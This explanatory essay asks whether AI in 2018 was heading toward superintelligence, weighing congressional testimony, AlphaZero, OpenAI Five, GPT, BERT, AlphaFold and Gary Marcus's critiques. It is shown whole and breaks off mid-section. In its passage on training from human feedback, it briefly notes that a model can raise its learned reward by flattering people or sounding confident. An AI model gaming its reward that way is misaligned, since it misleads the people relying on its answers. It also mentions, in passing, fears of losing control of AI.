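# Was AI in 2018 on a path toward superintelligence? The evidence on direction, speed and leadership

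## The question in 2018: terms and opposing answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Serious participants in the debate agreed that nobody had built one by 2018, but they disagreed about whether AI was heading toward one. Since 2012, deep learning had brought computers level with people on a series of separate tasks, and researchers, company leaders and legislators drew very different conclusions about where this would end. Some saw deep learning as powerful statistics with no obvious route to anything like a human mind. Others thought machines able to do most human work might be only years away, and that much stronger ones might follow.

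### How a neural network learns, and what changed in 2012

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of units that do simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, alters the total slightly and passes it on. The last layer gives the answer, such as a score for "dog" and a score for "cat".

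A network with random weights gives worthless answers, and training improves the weights. An engineer feeds in a photograph already labelled by a person. A formula measures how wrong the network's answer was, and calculus gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error. The computer adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. A weight w becomes w − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error rises as w rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After millions of adjustments, the network sorts photographs well without anyone having written rules about ears or whiskers. If training has succeeded, it also sorts photographs that were not in the training set well. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers.

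A network can also learn without human labels. It can train on ordinary text by predicting a missing word and comparing the prediction with the original. In reinforcement learning, it can play a game repeatedly and strengthen whatever led to a win.

*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, a written statement to Congress from June 2018, outlines the history of neural networks. Brockman was co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco. The networks of 2018 had a form that researchers devised in the 1980s, when computers could run only tiny networks that solved no interesting problems. By 2012 computers were fast enough for a team that included Ilya Sutskever, later another of OpenAI's founders, to train a much larger network to categorise images, and it did so far better than any rival method. On a difficult standard test, accuracy rose from 75%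 in 2011, without neural networks, to about 98% in 2017; people score around 95%. Speech recognition and translation soon switched to neural networks too.

The 2012 result owed much to faster machines running an idea some thirty years old. One could conclude that still larger networks would go much further, or that the field had found a very good way to recognise patterns and would need quite different ideas for everything else. By 2018, nothing had settled which conclusion was right.

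### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes and advises Congress on technology, defined narrow and general AI in its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Narrow AI covers applications, such as tax software, that provide expertise in one domain or complete one kind of task. General AI exhibits intelligence comparable to a human's, "or beyond", across the range of contexts in which people interact. In the transcript of a June hearing, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Representative Barbara Comstock of Virginia illustrates the distinction by saying that a machine that excels at poker could not parallel park a car.

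OpenAI instead defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) in economic terms. Brockman described it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that founded companies, designed drugs and wrote books better than people do could meet this definition but not GAO's, if it performed very badly in some ordinary human setting that nobody pays for. Asked at the hearing what counted as most economically valuable work, Brockman mentioned starting companies and cleaning up disaster sites, and conceded that the field had no agreed definition.

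GAO's words "or beyond" also include superintelligence in general AI, but it is better to separate the two. AGI is broad ability at about human level, while superintelligence is ability far above that level in nearly every domain. A program that beats every human at the board game Go is superhuman at that game but is still narrow AI.

People in 2018 could call the same systems narrow or general because each trained network was narrow, while the technique used to train them was general. A network trained to play Go could not translate French, but Brockman told Congress that one method now served for images, speech and translation, depending on the data. He added that researchers who went after harder problems had ended up building more general learning systems, because they let the machine learn more for itself. That is true of the method, but a general method that produces separate narrow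 systems is not yet AGI.

### Three claims inside one question

To say that AI in 2018 was "on a path to superintelligence" is to make at least three claims:

- (a) The methods of the day, improved and enlarged, would reach human level.
- (b) This would happen soon.
- (c) Human level would lead on to superintelligence.

The claims are partly independent. Claim (b) depends on (a), but a person can accept (a) and still expect the work to take a century. Claim (c) depends on neither, because someone who considers deep learning a dead end can still believe that human-level machines, whenever and however they arrive, would not stay at human level for long.

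"Soon" also needs to be defined in years. Brockman spoke mainly of the next five years and GAO's witness spoke of decades, so neither directly addressed the many years in between. AGI in 2030, for example, would be strong evidence against the GAO witness's view but hardly any against Brockman's.

Most of the public argument in 2018 was about (a) and (b), while (c) received little more than passing mentions. Comstock quoted Elon Musk's warning that AI threatens civilisation and wondered whether people might one day lose control of their machines. Brockman wrote that AGI would speed up economic growth and make the world more different from 2018 than 2018 was from the 1500s, but this was a forecast about society, not an argument that machines would go on to surpass people in everything. The claim has since become a research topic. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind,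 examines four pathways from human-level systems to superintelligence and the bottlenecks that might block them.

### The World Economic Forum video

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, posed the question in roughly these words in a short video that was online by spring 2018. According to a description that survives in Lifeboat Foundation's *AI on Track to Achieving Superintelligence?* (2018), the video was about whether people should fear the pace of AI or worry that this fear might stifle innovation, and which companies and countries were ahead.

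Two of the speakers compared AI with human intelligence. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who had run Google's business in China and now headed the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, called AI "really more of an optimizer", according to 33rd Square's *Is AI on Track to Achieving Super Intelligence?*, and said it was not intelligent in the way people are. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who was then also chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, described what people do: "We acquire knowledge, we abstract, we create." She thought machines were far from that. Neither expected AGI soon, though Lee added that narrow systems alone would change society a great deal.

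Lee's reasons came partly from his own career. In The China Project's *'Go into a field with human-to-human interaction'* (2018), an interview from September 2017, he recalled entering AI to find out how humans think by building machines that act like them. He said he had been "all wrong" about that, and that the field had ended up with "a fantastic pattern-recognizer". His view had changed little by 2021, when he told a conference that AI works differently from the brain, and that it is good at numerical optimisation over large amounts of data but very poor at common sense, insight and creativity (Mind Matters, *COSM 2021*, 2021).

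Lee's description of the systems of 2018 seems accurate, because training a network is optimisation, and the formula above only reduces an error. But (a) is about what larger versions of those systems could do. To deny (a) because the systems are "optimizers", one must also assume that reducing an error can never produce abstraction or common sense, however large the network and however rich the data.

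Lee himself later said something close to the opposite. He told The Economic Club of New York (2024) that older AI had been "plagued" by the need to retrain it for every domain, and that training a system to predict the next word across the world's text "has forced AI to build up its own intelligence". A month earlier, in the World Economic Forum session *The Expanding Universe of Generative Models* (2024), he had expected progress to slow a little but continue "at incredible rates". By then Lee had founded an AI company, 01.AI, so he was not a neutral judge. Still, the mechanism he credited in 2024 was optimisation, which had distinguished AI from intelligence in 2018.

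### The House hearing of 26 June 2018

Li gave fuller reasons a few months later, before two subcommittees of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Their staff had written in the *Hearing Charter* (2018) that members should come to understand the difference between narrow and general intelligence. Before the witnesses testified, Comstock, who chaired the hearing, said in her opening remarks that "we are decades away" from AGI.

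Li gave no date. She described AI as a science only sixty years old, perhaps still in its "pre-Newtonian" days, and in her written *House Science Committee Testimony* she called it a powerful tool "we're only just beginning to understand". She said the next generation of systems would need a deeper understanding of context, which would take closer work with neuroscience and cognitive science. She had just spent days in intensive care with her mother, and she told the members that a nurse there does hundreds of different tasks in a single shift and that it was very hard to imagine machines replacing the whole profession.

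Li's argument bears on (a) as well as (b), because if an understanding of context has to come from other sciences, enlarging the networks of 2018 will not supply it. The youth of the field is a weaker argument. A young science may have a long way to go, but nobody can say how quickly it will get there, and Brockman was relying on that uncertainty.

Brockman argued that AI rests on data, computing power and algorithms, and that the first two were becoming less of a constraint. Newer systems could learn from unlabelled material (one OpenAI network had learned from 7,000 books) or generate their own data in simulation. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months, and he expected the growth to continue for at least five more years. There was plenty of room to use that power, because the networks of the day had about as many artificial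 neurons as an insect has biological ones, though he warned that the numbers are not directly comparable. The remaining question was whether near-term improvements in algorithms, together with the extra computing power, would be enough for AGI. "We don't know the answer to this question today," he told the members, but given the pace of progress "we can't confidently rule it out."

The premises support only this modest conclusion. Cheaper inputs do not show that AGI is near, because nobody knows how much input it takes, but they do remove one reason for being sure that it is far away. Representative Daniel Lipinski asked why Brockman's view differed from GAO's. Brockman replied that the growth in computing "doesn't mean that it's going to happen soon", but that it did mean "we're in a fog" for the next five years. He did not know GAO's report well enough to say what it had missed.

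Tim Persons, GAO's chief scientist, had told the subcommittees that general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all". In reply to Brockman, he accepted that computing power, data and algorithms were all advancing together, but said many people in the field were "mildly skeptical" about how fast general AI might come. He said the problems were extremely complex, and that working through every facet of a large data set was much easier said than done. Imitating human intelligence was harder still when nobody had properly defined or understood it. The experts GAO consulted had talked about making people better at their work, not about replacing them. Lipinski, short of time, then cut him off.

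The argument from definition is strong when programmers must write intelligence down as rules. It is weaker against deep learning, which had produced good image classifiers without anyone first defining what a dog is, and weaker still if AGI is defined by the work a machine does, regardless of how it does it. The point about complexity is better, but Persons did not say which problems he thought more computing would leave unsolved.

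GAO's report makes only one claim about timing, which is that "some observers believe" general AI is unlikely for decades. The claim appears twice in nearly the same words, and GAO neither names the observers nor gives their reasons. Its main source was a forum of 21 experts in July 2017. The agenda covered cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services and had no session on general AI, although Jack Clark of OpenAI took part. Persons (2018) kept the cautious "some observers believe" in *Artificial Intelligence*, his written statement for the hearing, but when he spoke he made the claim a flat forecast and added "if at all" at the end.

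GAO comes closest to giving a supporting reason in a scheme it borrowed from John Launchbury of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Launchbury divides AI into three waves. First-wave systems follow rules that experts wrote. Second-wave systems, which use machine learning, classify and predict well but have no grasp of context and minimal reasoning. The third wave, which he thought had only just begun, would add context, abstraction and explanation. If he is right, there is reason to doubt (a), because deep learning belongs to the second wave. But the example of third-wave technology is a ship that sails itself for months, which is far short of general AI. GAO also reported some evidence on the other side. A network first trained on ordinary photographs needed fewer medical images to match specialists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease, so what it had learned in one domain carried over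 to another.

Bill Foster, a physicist and member of Congress, had used neural networks to classify particle collisions in the 1990s and had recently worked through a tutorial on Google's modern software. He said the algorithms were "not so different" but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking", and he expected a huge leap forward even without brilliant new ideas. He also said the opinions of GAO's experts, which were a year old, were already a little dated.

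### Proved true, or justified at the time

Seven years after its first video, the Forum released another called *Very powerful AI is close. How close?* (2025). The title presupposes that AI is heading toward great power and leaves open only how soon it will get there. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that some of the field's best-known figures still disagreed that January about how far off such AI was.

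Whether a view from 2018 later proved true does not show whether its holder had good reasons for it at the time. Someone who expected rapid progress after 2018 because of *The Terminator* was right about the progress, but had worse grounds than a sceptic who had studied the systems and found them lacking.

The distinction matters here because the speakers were making different kinds of statement. Lee and Li described existing machines, and they could be entirely right about those while telling their audience little about the machines of 2026. Persons relayed a forecast. Events can count against it and it may still prove right, but either way GAO published little support for it. Brockman's claim, "we can't rule it out", was about the evidence itself. AGI had not arrived by 2023, when his five years were up, but that does not refute the claim, just as AGI's arrival would not have vindicated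 it. The only fair test is whether the evidence available in June 2018 left a real chance open, setting aside what larger networks later did. Nobody at the hearing could show that they would do it, and Brockman did not claim to.

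## What the leading AI systems of 2018 could do

Much of the evidence came from working systems. On 25 June 2018, the day before Brockman spoke to Congress, OpenAI announced that a team of five neural networks had started to beat amateurs at the video game Dota 2. Earlier that month it had published a language model called GPT. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published the first results from its board-game program AlphaZero in late 2017 and the full evaluation in December 2018. Google's language model BERT (October) and DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold (December) came after the hearing but belong in any assessment of the year.

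Optimists saw a few techniques succeeding in one field after another. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *AI Breakthroughs and Challenges in 2018 with David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy* (2019), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy said that results that once came every ten years now came almost every month, and that the pace would probably increase. Sceptics could answer that researchers had picked problems that suited the techniques, such as a game that a computer can replay millions of times or a test with an answer key. Both descriptions fit the facts to some extent, depending on what inputs the systems received, how they learned, and how much people had set up for them beforehand.

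### AlphaZero

Chess programs had played better than any person for two decades, but they could do nothing else. The strongest, such as Stockfish, examined tens of millions of positions a second and scored them by rules that expert players and programmers had written and tuned by hand. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) describes AlphaZero, which replaced the hand-written scoring rules with a neural network and a general search method. AlphaZero was given only the rules of each game, and it learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

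AlphaZero's network takes a position s and outputs a pair (p, v). Here p assigns a probability to each possible move, as a guess at which moves are worth considering, and v estimates the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before moving, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which follows many lines of play from the current position and favors moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried. The number of visits to each move yields a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because the search has looked ahead.

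Training starts from random weights, so the first games are nonsense. Each game ends in an actual result z, and the computer then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss function is large if the network misjudged who would win. The second is large if its guesses differ from the moves the search preferred, and the third keeps the weights small. As the network's guesses improve, so does the search, which then gives the network better moves to imitate. Training uses no human games.

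After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. After twelve hours of training in shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against the champion program Elmo, and after thirteen days of training in Go, it won 61% against DeepMind's earlier Go program. The short training times are a little misleading, because 5,000 specialised chips generated the practice games. Nine hours on that many chips is about five years on one. The programs also ran on different hardware in the chess match, since Stockfish could not use such chips. But AlphaZero examined only 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

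How little changed between the games is stronger evidence of growing generality than these scores. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, the same network design and nearly the same settings for all three. Their earlier Go program had made use of the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected. Chess has no such symmetry, so they left this technique out of AlphaZero, which still beat the earlier program. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that game-playing software could be both general and strong. Even David Krueger, a doctoral student in Montreal and the more sceptical guest on the Future of Life Institute podcast, called the technique novel and the achievement real.

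Yet the team trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network had learned nothing about Go. In all three games, both players can see the whole board, the rules are exact and the result is indisputable. The search needs exact rules to work out the position that follows each move, and nobody can supply such rules for the hospital ward that Li described to Congress. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), conceded that AI systems were "often failing when presented with even slightly modified tasks", and presented AlphaZero as an important step towards overcoming this. An algorithm that can learn a modified game from scratch is useful, but AlphaZero did not demonstrate that a trained player could cope with the modification without retraining.

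### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a harder game for a program to play. Two teams of five players, each controlling a "hero", fight across a map for about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the area around its own units. A program that acts on every fourth frame makes some 20,000 moves in a game, compared with about 80 in chess. Most of these moves have little effect, and the result may come half an hour later, so it is hard to work out which moves contributed to it.

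Researchers had generally believed that such long games would require new algorithms, perhaps ones that plan in large steps and fill in the small ones afterwards. OpenAI (2018) believed this too when it began the project, but later abandoned that belief. It ran an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores. PPO makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. It also limits the size of each change so that one unusual batch of games does not ruin what the network has learned.

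A copy of the network controlled each hero. It received about 20,000 numbers describing the state of the game, and it used no tree search and no human games. Every day it played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota, 80% against its current version and 20% against older versions, to avoid settling into a strategy that worked only against the current one. The designers rewarded it for measures human players track, such as wealth and kills, and subtracted the other team's average reward.

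A reward n moves in the future counted for γⁿ times its value. At 7.5 moves a second, a γ of 0.998 halved a reward's weight every 46 seconds. During training the team raised γ to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life to five minutes. The networks learned to give up gold early in the game for control of the map, as professionals do.

By June 2018 the system was beating amateurs under a restricted set of rules. On 5 August it won a best-of-three match against former professionals and commentators ranked in the top 0.05% of players, though it lost the last game after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it played stronger opponents at The International, the game's world championship. It lost to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming after 51 minutes and to a group of Chinese stars after 45, according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018). An outside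 party had chosen the heroes for these games. OpenAI had also just removed a rule that gave every hero its own invulnerable courier to fetch supplies, but it did not blame that change for the defeats. Both human teams found ways to trap the bots in situations they could not escape, according to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players*.

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement since the system's earlier defeats mainly to eight times as much training compute. The system had played about 45,000 years of Dota, up from 10,000 at the time of those defeats, and the newer version beat the older one in 99.9% of games.

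One match cannot show whether a system has odd weaknesses, so OpenAI let the public play against its Dota 2 system for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) reports that the system won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing 42 games to 29 teams. That figure counts 3,140 abandoned games as wins, but the win rate is still about 99% without them. The exploits from August 2018 had mostly stopped working, though nobody had explicitly corrected the system's mistakes.

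But OpenAI Five played a limited version of Dota. It could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes that players normally choose from. OpenAI had trained it with up to 25 for several weeks, and its play with the new heroes had reached only about the 95th percentile of players when time ran out. Handwritten scripts decided the order in which heroes bought equipment. The networks also received the positions and health of all visible units instantly, while a person has to look and click to find them.

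Brockman concluded from the project that if one can simulate a problem at a large enough scale, "there's no barrier to what you can do with this" (quoted in PCGamesInsider.biz). He had some evidence from outside games, since OpenAI had used the same training system to teach a robotic hand to turn a block entirely in simulation, and the skill carried over to a physical hand. His talk for O'Reilly (2018) was about the "increasing generality" of the company's game-playing, robotic and language systems.

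Brockman's argument depends on having a simulator that is both fast and accurate, and few problems come with one. OpenAI also wrote that the need for massive amounts of experience could make the method impractical elsewhere. Krueger, speaking before the victory over OG, called progress on the big strategy games "a little bit of a let down" and said the Dota bots relied on crutches. Yampolskiy replied, about a similar DeepMind program for the game StarCraft, that a machine that wins through faster reactions has still won. That is a fair point about performance, but such a win is weak evidence of generality, because fast reactions in StarCraft don't show that a system could run a company.

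The OG match showed that scale was enough to bring the Dota bots to the top, without a new kind of algorithm. OpenAI's own researchers had not expected this. The match did not show how far the result would extend to problems without a simulator.

### GPT and BERT

Language models avoid the need for a simulator, because people have already written an enormous amount of text. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, started from the problem that labelled examples are scarce and raw text is plentiful. They trained a network on about 7,000 unpublished books to guess each word from the ones before it. Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. The training maximises

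L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

where uᵢ is the token to be guessed and k is the number of earlier tokens the network can see, up to 512 in this case.

The network was a transformer, a design that Google researchers had introduced in 2017. For each token, every layer of a transformer assigns weights to the other tokens available to it and mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. This lets the network connect a pronoun to a name several sentences earlier. Older designs processed text one word at a time and tended to lose information from much earlier in the text.

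After this pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model for each test by adding a small output layer and continuing training on that test's labelled examples. They turned every kind of question into a single string of text, for instance by joining a passage, a question and a possible answer with marker symbols. GPT set new records on 9 of 12 datasets. It scored 86.5% at choosing the right ending for a short story, up from a previous best of 77.6%, and 59.0% on English exams for Chinese school pupils, up from 53.3%. It did worse than an earlier system on a small dataset that tested whether one sentence follows from another, scoring 56% against 61.7%.

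*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) changed the prediction task by having the network fill in hidden tokens from the words on both sides. It selected 15% of tokens for prediction and replaced most of them with a blank symbol. Because blanks would not appear in later use, it replaced some of the selected tokens with random ones and left a few unchanged. The network also learned to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source text. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, the larger BERT model scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for GPT four months earlier.

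Devlin and colleagues attributed BERT's advantage over GPT to its use of context on both sides of a word. A smaller BERT, which they built to match GPT in size, also clearly outperformed GPT. But BERT was also trained on English Wikipedia, which brought its training text to roughly four times GPT's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of two-sided context.

An optimist would have been struck that one pretrained network, BERT, could serve as the starting point for a dozen different tests and be adapted to each in an hour or less on a single machine. OpenAI also found that its pretrained GPT model could do some tasks with no fine-tuning. To sort film reviews, the researchers added the word "very" after a sentence and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. This was right about 80% of the time. Performance on such tasks rose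 steadily as the model got better at predicting the next word. GPT had been trained on a single machine with eight graphics processors, so there was plenty of room to enlarge it.

Sceptics also had good evidence, much of it from OpenAI. Without fine-tuning, the model did worse at answering questions than a crude program that compared words. The company warned that text gives an incomplete and sometimes false picture of the world, and that language networks still behaved strangely on unusual inputs. Other researchers were demonstrating this strange behaviour in their own experiments. After fine-tuning, each task had its own copy of the network, and most of the tests involved picking a label or marking a stretch of text, so the finished systems were again narrow. Pretraining, however, was a broader problem than Go. It had a clear score, the accuracy of the guesses, but it covered anything people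 write about.

Few people seem to have considered GPT and BERT the main AI development of 2018. The Future of Life Institute's list of topics for its podcast about that year includes StarCraft, protein folding, robot hands and artificial faces, but not GPT or BERT.

### AlphaFold at CASP13

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take years. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, research groups predict protein structures from the amino acid sequence alone, and judges then compare the predictions with measured structures. AlphaFold entered the thirteenth round in 2018, in the category for proteins that have no close relative with a known structure.

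Its main input was a set of related sequences from many organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. From such patterns, and from tens of thousands of known structures, a neural network learned to predict the distance between each pair of amino acids. It gave a whole range of distances with a probability for each. The program then turned these into a score for any proposed shape x, roughly

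V(x) = −Σ log [P(dᵢⱼ(x)) / P₀(dᵢⱼ(x))]

summed over all pairs, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between amino acids i and j in that shape, P is the network's prediction and P₀ is what one would expect without knowing the sequence. Low scores are good. Starting from a rough shape, the program moved the chain bit by bit in whichever direction lowered the score, after adding some terms from physics.

AlphaFold came first in this category by a wide margin. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives its total on CASP's standardised scale as 52.8, compared with 36.6 for the next group. AlphaFold produced accurate structures for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, according to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*.

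The most useful contemporary assessment is *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, by Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had competed against AlphaFold. It describes the advance as about two contests' worth of progress in one, and places the program in a line of work some seven years old. Academic groups had developed the method of inferring contacts from related sequences, and one of them, led by Jinbo Xu, had independently moved to predicting distances just before the results came out. DeepMind's team went further by using the full range of probabilities, and discovered halfway through the contest that simple step-by-step minimisation could replace the usual elaborate folding procedures. AlQuraishi guessed that about half the gain came from such ideas and half from superb engineering. The organisers' report, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede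 and colleagues, 2019), also attributes the round's "dramatic progress" to deep learning that predicted distances, a method other groups used too.

AlphaFold was good evidence that deep learning could help with serious science, where no simulator can score each attempt as a win or a loss. It was weaker evidence for a single general learner. Unlike AlphaZero, which came from the same laboratory, AlphaFold did not learn by self-play, and specialists had built a great deal of biology into its inputs and scoring. DeepMind had also chosen the problem carefully. *De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning*, the slides by Evans, Jumper and colleagues for the contest, gave "clear goals and rich data" as part of its appeal. Krueger saw no general insight about AI in the result and thought the field would have got there within a few years anyway. Yampolskiy replied that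 one could say this of almost any invention, including the telephone.

AlQuraishi thought the problem was not yet solved. He thought predictions might get the overall shape right in about four years if the trend held, but saw no real reason to expect that without new ideas. His caution was reasonable on the evidence available, but progress was faster than he projected. Two years later, AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest with a median score above 90 out of 100. Its design included new ideas, among them a form of transformer, as *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction* describes.

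### From the systems of 2018 to the models of 2026

Training GPT took about one petaflop/s-day of computing, while OpenAI Five, which played Dota, used about 800 over its lifetime. Yet the frontier models of 2026 descend mainly from GPT. OpenAI Five also contributed to that line of models, but later.

The first step was to enlarge the language model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was more than ten times the size of any earlier network. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, many people had expected such growth to bring diminishing returns, but these did not appear. The biggest change was that people could describe a task in ordinary words, perhaps with a few examples, and GPT-3 would often carry it out with no further training. The trick with the word "very" had become the normal way to use the model. This removed one of the better objections to GPT and BERT,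 that every task needed its own copy of the network. BERT's design, which fills gaps using the words on both sides, is awkward for writing new text, and GPT's became the standard.

A model that predicts text does not necessarily do what a user wants. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training material. OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, addressed this by training on human feedback. People wrote example answers for the network to imitate, then ranked several of its own answers to the same request. A second network learned to give each answer a score r, so that the probability that people would prefer answer A to answer B was σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model towards answers with higher scores, using PPO, the algorithm that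 had trained OpenAI Five.

This matters for the objection about clear scores. A network can learn from people's choices to score roughly how helpful an answer is, even though nobody can write down a formula for it. The score is only a stand-in for helpfulness, so a model can raise it by flattering people or sounding sure of itself. Go doesn't have this problem, because winning is exactly what the designers want.

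In 2024, laboratories began adding reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In DeepSeek's published method, the model tries the same problem several times, a program checks the final answers or runs the code, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Developers have since extended this training to agents, which issue commands and use the results to choose their next action over many steps. As in Dota, the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, which makes training difficult.

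AlphaZero, too, had learned by trial and error against an automatic check. But it could start from random play, because even two bad players will produce a winner in a board game. Random text will almost never contain a correct proof, so reinforcement learning became useful for reasoning only after pretraining had enabled language models to solve some of the problems. AlphaZero's tree search mostly disappeared from general-purpose models. It survived in specialised systems such as DeepMind's AlphaProof of 2024, which combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method to search for mathematical proofs.

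Later systems kept the transformer, next-word pretraining and PPO or its close relatives, all of which were in use in 2018. Learning from human preferences was not new in 2022 either, since researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published the basic method in 2017. Later work added a vast increase in scale, instructions in place of fine-tuning, and ways of combining reinforcement learning with a pretrained model. This is fairly strong evidence that the methods of 2018 could be taken much further, but not quite that they only needed enlarging, because a larger GPT alone would have lacked the later training. Leading laboratories have stopped publishing their full methods, so this account is less certain for 2026 than for 2018.

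Reasoning models still learn in closed domains, as a sceptic of 2018 might point out. Mathematics and programming have exact rules, and results can be definitively judged right or wrong, which makes automatic checking possible. But on a hard problem, that judgement is much less helpful than the score in a game. Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, can confirm a finished proof but provides no guidance on how to find one.

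## Tests of what deep learning could not do

AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and BERT did well on problems that closely resembled their training. By early 2018, several groups had tested trained networks on slightly changed problems and found that their scores fell. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had criticised neural networks since the 1990s, collected these results in January 2018 in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. He argued that deep learning might be approaching its limits and that AGI would need other techniques alongside it.

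### Ten concerns and the argument behind them

Marcus raised ten concerns about deep learning:

1. It needs enormous amounts of data, while a person can learn a new word from one definition.
2. What it learns is superficial and transfers poorly to other tasks.
3. It has no natural way to handle hierarchy, such as a clause inside a sentence.
4. It struggles to draw conclusions that a text only implies.
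5. People cannot see how it reaches its answers.
6. It makes little use of existing knowledge, such as Newton's laws.
7. It does not distinguish causes from correlations.
8. It works best in a stable world, so it suits Go better than politics.
9. Its answers are usually good, but nobody can fully trust them.
10. Engineers cannot easily build larger reliable systems out of it.

Nine of the ten headings in the paper include "thus far", so Marcus was describing the systems of the day. But he traced most of the limits he listed to one cause, which he did not expect more deep learning to fix. He argued that a network can handle new cases that lie among its training examples (interpolation) but not cases outside them (extrapolation).

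Marcus's simplest evidence was an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, so that f(12) = 12, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then copied other even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, giving f(15) = 14, for example. Adding units or layers did not help.

This happened because training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient ∂E/∂w, which is itself proportional to the input that the weight carries. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input digit was always 0 during training and its weights never changed. The target for the last output digit was also always 0, so the network learned to output 0 there whatever the input. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, it therefore returned 1110, which is 14. A line of ordinary computer code that sets the output equal to the input works for any value. Marcus thought AI needed rules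 of that kind, which use variables.

"Copy the number" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0" fit the even numbers equally well, and people choose the first because they have met copying before. The experiment therefore shows that the network lacked this background, but leaves open whether a network could get it from other data. Marcus anticipated this objection and reported that training the networks on odd numbers in a different context made no difference. However, those networks had only three layers, and nobody had yet tried the same thing with a very large one.

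### Small changes to Breakout

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. DeepMind's networks were famous for playing it, and a widely shared video credited one with discovering that tunnelling through the wall was the best strategy. Marcus replied that the network did not understand what a wall was.

He relied here on researchers at Vicarious, a Californian AI company. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained a DeepMind algorithm called A3C on the standard game, then had it play altered versions with no further training. They compared it with their own design, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect about objects (a ball that touches a brick destroys it, and a reward follows) and plans by working backwards from a reward. The average scores were:

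| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C, also given object positions | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| One group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The gap is wide, but Kansky and colleagues give no score for A3C on the standard game, so the experiment does not show how much of A3C's weakness came from the changes. They trained it on 200,000 frames, when Atari research commonly used tens of millions. The Schema Network also received a perfect list of objects, and the game had no randomness. Marcus granted that the network apparently lacked the generality of DeepMind's system, which had learned dozens of games. Still, Marcus's start-up had seen similar failures in a slalom game, and DeepMind conceded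 in 2018 that AI systems often failed at slightly modified tasks.

### One added sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), two Stanford researchers, ran a better-controlled test on language in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They used SQuAD, a collection of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a span of text from the paragraph. The usual score, F1, measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The best system of the time scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2, so machines seemed close to human performance.

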